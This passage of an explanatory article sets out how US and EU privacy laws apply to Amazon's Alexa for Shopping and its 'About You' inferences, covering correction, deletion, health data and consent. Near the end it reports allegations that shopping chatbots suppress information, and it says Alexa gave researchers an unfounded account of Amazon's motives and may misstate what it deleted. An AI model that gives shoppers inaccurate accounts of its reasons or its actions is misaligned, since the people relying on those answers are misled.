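The difference between "about" and "from" also affects what a consumer can have corrected or deleted. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), consumers can ask a business to correct inaccurate information it "maintains about the consumer", but to delete only information it collected from them. Read literally, the rules let the grandmother make Amazon delete her chats about diapers, subject to exceptions, but perhaps not its conclusion that she has a baby.

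That conclusion is false, however, so she can ask Amazon to correct it. A shopper whose entry is embarrassing but accurate is worse off, because she has nothing to correct and the deletion right may not apply. The Remove link on About You could help that shopper more than the statute.

A correction request should identify the exact entry, state what is wrong and include the screenshot. The California Privacy Protection Agency says that since January, a business that got the wrong information from someone else must either name that source or tell it to make the correction. This rule won't help with a guess Amazon made from its own records. Amazon says in its privacy notice that when customers update information, it usually keeps a copy of the earlier version. It doesn't say whether that applies to About You, which didn't exist when Amazon wrote the notice.

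Amazon reported that it received no correction requests from its US customers in 2024, while they started 14.9 million requests to close an account and delete its data. Amazon's records almost certainly contained mistakes. The likely explanation is that people fixed names and addresses in their account settings, which Amazon didn't count, and that few knew they could formally dispute anything else.

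Deletion is less selective. Amazon's help page tells people who want permanent deletion to close their accounts, and Amazon treats account closure and data deletion as one process in its annual figures. Customers abandoned or failed to verify 9.3 million of those 14.9 million requests, and the rest took a median of about 24 days. Anyone who wants to keep shopping is better off starting with the separate controls for chats and About You, then making a written request that names any other data they want deleted.

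### Recommendations and the rules on automated decisions

California's new regulations include rights over "automated decisionmaking technology", but the duties apply only to a business that uses it to make a "significant decision", and they begin on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The definitions, in force since 1 January 2026, count predicting someone's preferences or interests as profiling. Alexa for Shopping appears to do this, but profiling alone does not trigger the duties.

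A significant decision is one that gives or denies someone a loan or other financial service, housing, education, work or healthcare. The regulations specifically exclude advertising, which earlier drafts had covered. Ordinary product recommendations, such as suggesting one air fryer over another, aren't on the list either, so these rules don't cover them.

Some decisions connected to shopping could be covered. The definition of lending includes installment plans, so if software alone decided whether a shopper could pay for a dishwasher in installments, the shopper might have rights over that decision, though not over the software's choice of dishwasher. Deciding whether someone can have a medical consultation could also be a decision about healthcare, but suggesting a vitamin is only a product recommendation.

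Amazon says it does no profiling that leads to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects under the Colorado and Oregon laws. This is probably correct for shopping suggestions.

### Health guesses and Washington's law

Washington State has a much stricter law for health data, the My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses on 31 March 2024. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it covers health information that a business derives from non-health data. The act could therefore cover a guess, based on ginger sweets and a larger bra, that someone is pregnant.

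A business needs consent to collect or share such data, except when it needs the data to provide something the person has requested. If the father in the earlier example asks for nut-free snacks, Amazon can reasonably use his daughter's allergy to answer. The exception would be harder to apply to a row of allergy products on his homepage a month later, since he didn't ask for it, and seems even harder to apply to an unprompted guess about a pregnancy.

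Amazon's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Disclosure* (2025), written for Washington and Nevada, has a short list of what may count as consumer health data. The list includes allergies that customers provide when they subscribe to Alexa Emergency Assist, health insurance details, information about injuries from claims against Amazon, and biometric data such as palm scans. The list doesn't mention allergies that come up in ordinary conversation with Alexa, or anything Amazon infers from orders.

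The list gives examples, so Amazon hasn't ruled those out. But its list of uses doesn't include recommendations or personalization. Either Amazon keeps health data out of both, or it doesn't regard a remark about a nut allergy as consumer health data, or the disclosure, dated July 2025, ten months before the merger, is out of date. A Washington customer could find out more by requesting access and asking specifically about health inferences.

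The Act also lets individuals sue, which the CCPA allows only after certain data breaches. Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes that the Act protects Washington residents and other people whose health data a business collects in the state. Amazon has its headquarters in Seattle, so customers outside Washington might try to use the Act, but they would have to show that Amazon collected their health data in Washington.

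Amazon was the defendant in that first lawsuit, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, which began on 10 February 2025. Proskauer (2025), another law firm, explains that the case concerns health data and tracking technology. It does not involve the shopping assistant. The plaintiff alleges that Amazon collected biometric and location data through software inside other companies' apps, and that the data could show when someone was seeking health services. In a denial quoted by News From The States, Amazon said that its agreements prohibit app publishers from sending it such data, and that it discards any it receives by accident.

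The current status of *Maxwell* is unclear. A ruling could still matter to shoppers if it settles how directly data must point to someone's health before the Act applies, because the same question applies to Amazon's shopping records.

### What Amazon has to ask in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost every company that handles personal data, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) adds to it. In its March 2026 profiling report, filed under the DMA, Amazon described how it follows both laws.

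Under Article 5(2) of the DMA, Amazon needs consent before it combines personal data from the store with data from another Amazon service, or uses data from one in the other. Amazon gives the example of showing customers TV programs in the store that resemble ones they watched on Prime Video. Consent under the GDPR has to be a specific and informed choice, so Amazon can't rely on a line in its privacy notice. If a customer refuses, the DMA bars Amazon from asking again for the same purpose within a year.

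Amazon uses a two-layer prompt to ask customers for consent to combine their data across services. The first screen appears when a customer first visits the store or certain other Amazon services. Customers who choose to customize their consent reach a second screen with separate choices about the store and other services. The "Data Use Between Services" page in the account settings shows the same choices and lets customers withdraw consent later. Customers who decline or never answer shouldn't see recommendations that depend on the combined data.

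Amazon keeps the acceptance rate confidential, along with the number of people who have opted out of profiling. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether the prompt offers a real choice or just gets most people to click the nearest button.

Amazon profiles customers within its store without asking for consent, relying instead on "legitimate interests". Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets a company use personal data on this basis if it has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and doesn't override the rights of the people concerned. Amazon argues that profiling helps customers find products among millions and helps sellers reach buyers. It says its own assessment found the overall risk low, partly because customers can opt out.

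That argument is reasonable for a row of suggested novels but weaker for personal remarks, which are less obviously necessary. Amazon admits that it can also personalize without profiling, though it says this works less well. Legitimate interests are not enough for data about health, religion or sexual orientation, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects separately. A company will normally need explicit consent to recommend products based on such data.

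Amazon's report cites the provisions on consent and legitimate interests. The other rows in this table list the closest matching provisions in EU law.

| What Amazon describes | Provision behind it | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before combining services | DMA, Article 5(2) | Amazon can still use data from within the store |
| Withdrawing consent | GDPR, Article 7 | Doesn't by itself delete what Amazon holds |
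| Profiling within the store | GDPR, Article 6(1)(f) | Customers have to object; Amazon doesn't have to ask |
| Opting out of profiling-based recommendations | GDPR, Article 21, and the Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Simpler personalization continues |
| Keeping profiles for at most 13 months | GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | Orders and other records can last longer |

The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it but sets no specific time limit, so Amazon chose the 13 months itself. A profile from December 2026 that marks someone as interested in baby products should be gone by the end of January 2028. If Amazon still has that person's diaper orders, it could presumably create a new profile from them.

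Europeans also have rights of access, correction and erasure. A company must respond within a month, but can take two more months for complicated requests. Unlike the California regulations, the GDPR doesn't limit erasure to data that came from the customer, so an erasure request can more easily cover inferences about them.

The report is a limited guide to the assistant because it predates the assistant's launch in Germany and doesn't mention Alexa. It covers only nine EU stores, not Britain or the United States, and its customer figures are for 2025. Amazon has to update it at least once a year, so the next version should show whether Amazon still says it infers only which new products and services might interest its European customers.

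### One remark under two systems

Suppose a customer mentions a Bosch dishwasher to an Echo, and Amazon's store later recommends a Bosch part. In most of the United States, Amazon needs no separate permission for this. It has told customers that it personalizes its services, and it treats their use of those services as consent. In Germany, the customer must have agreed to let Amazon combine Echo and store data.

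California is somewhere in between. Under its regulations, a business needs consent to use personal information unless the use fits what people would reasonably expect or serves another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which the business collected the information. According to the regulations, someone who gives information while using one product might not expect the business to use it for a different one.

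Amazon would have a good defense in the dishwasher example, because the regulations also consider how clearly a business explains its practices, and Amazon advertises the shared memory as a feature. But clear disclosure is only one of five factors, which also include the type of information and the relationship between the customer and the business. A parent who asks an Echo about a child's trouble with reading probably doesn't expect to see dyslexia workbooks in a store, even if a help page mentions the connection. No court or regulator seems to have applied the rule to Alexa and the store.

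| | Most US states | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the store uses the remark | Disclosure is generally enough | Disclosure, and consent if the use would be unexpected | Consent to combine the services |
| If the customer ignores every notice | Amazon can generally use it | Amazon can use it if customers would expect that | Amazon can't use it |
| If the remark is about health | Depends on the state; Washington usually requires consent | The customer can limit some uses | Normally explicit consent as well |
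| To stop it later | Amazon's own controls | Amazon's controls, plus a correction request if it is wrong | Withdraw consent, opt out or request erasure |

The European column is least certain for conversations with Alexa for Shopping itself. Amazon could argue that someone who asks an Echo Show to compare dishwashers is already using the store, so there is no data from separate services to combine. That argument wouldn't work for a remark about homework or dinner. German and Austrian customers can check whether Alexa is listed on the "Data Use Between Services" page and, if it isn't, ask Amazon which choice covers it.

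The *Garner* case shows that disclosure can protect a company from deception claims in the United States. In the March 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington relied on the principle that a practice isn't deceptive if a company's policies openly provide for it. A court had applied the same principle in an earlier case to Amazon's use of Alexa recordings for advertising. The *Garner* plaintiffs also had no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading, so they couldn't show that they had lost anything because of them.

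People who didn't set up the device have a better legal position than those who did. The court let three of them, from Washington, Florida and Maryland, pursue wiretapping claims over accidental recordings. The plaintiffs had evidence of one to three false wakes per device per month. Lorlie Tesoriero, whose husband had set up their device, had agreed to nothing, and the court held that policies "somewhere on the internet" didn't establish her consent.

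However, her claim under Washington law covers only recordings from before the lawsuit. The court decided that she implicitly consented to later recordings because she knew about false wakes and kept living with the device. By that reasoning, learning how an Echo works can weaken a person's claim. The surviving claims never included commands that people give Alexa on purpose.

### Official action on the assistant

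As of early December 2026, no public investigation, regulator's complaint or lawmakers' letter seems to address About You or how Alexa for Shopping uses personal data. Regulators don't always announce inquiries, so a private one is possible.

Lawmakers have objected to the assistant on other grounds. In September, senators Tammy Baldwin and Rick Scott asked the FTC to investigate Amazon and Walmart over "made in USA" products (Singh, 2026, *Amazon, Walmart chatbots attract senator ire over ‘made in USA’ label snags*). They cited a study, from a think tank led by former FTC head Lina Khan, that concluded that the companies' shopping chatbots suppress information about American-made goods. Amazon called the suggestion that it deliberately withholds such information "fundamentally wrong", and the FTC declined to comment.

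The senators' evidence included Alexa's response when researchers asked why there was no filter for American products. According to the response, a filter would take sales away from Amazon's largest group of sellers. This is poor evidence of Amazon's reasons, because a language model can generate a plausible but unfounded explanation of its maker's motives. Its answers to shoppers about why it recommended something or whether it deleted a detail may be unreliable for the same reason, so they don't replace a formal request.

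Amazon provides a form for appealing a refused request. Californians can also complain to the state's privacy agency or its attorney general. EU customers can go to the data protection authority in their own country, which will usually involve its counterpart in Luxembourg, where Amazon runs its European stores. A dated request, Amazon's reply and a screenshot of the About You entry would give any of these regulators something specific to investigate.
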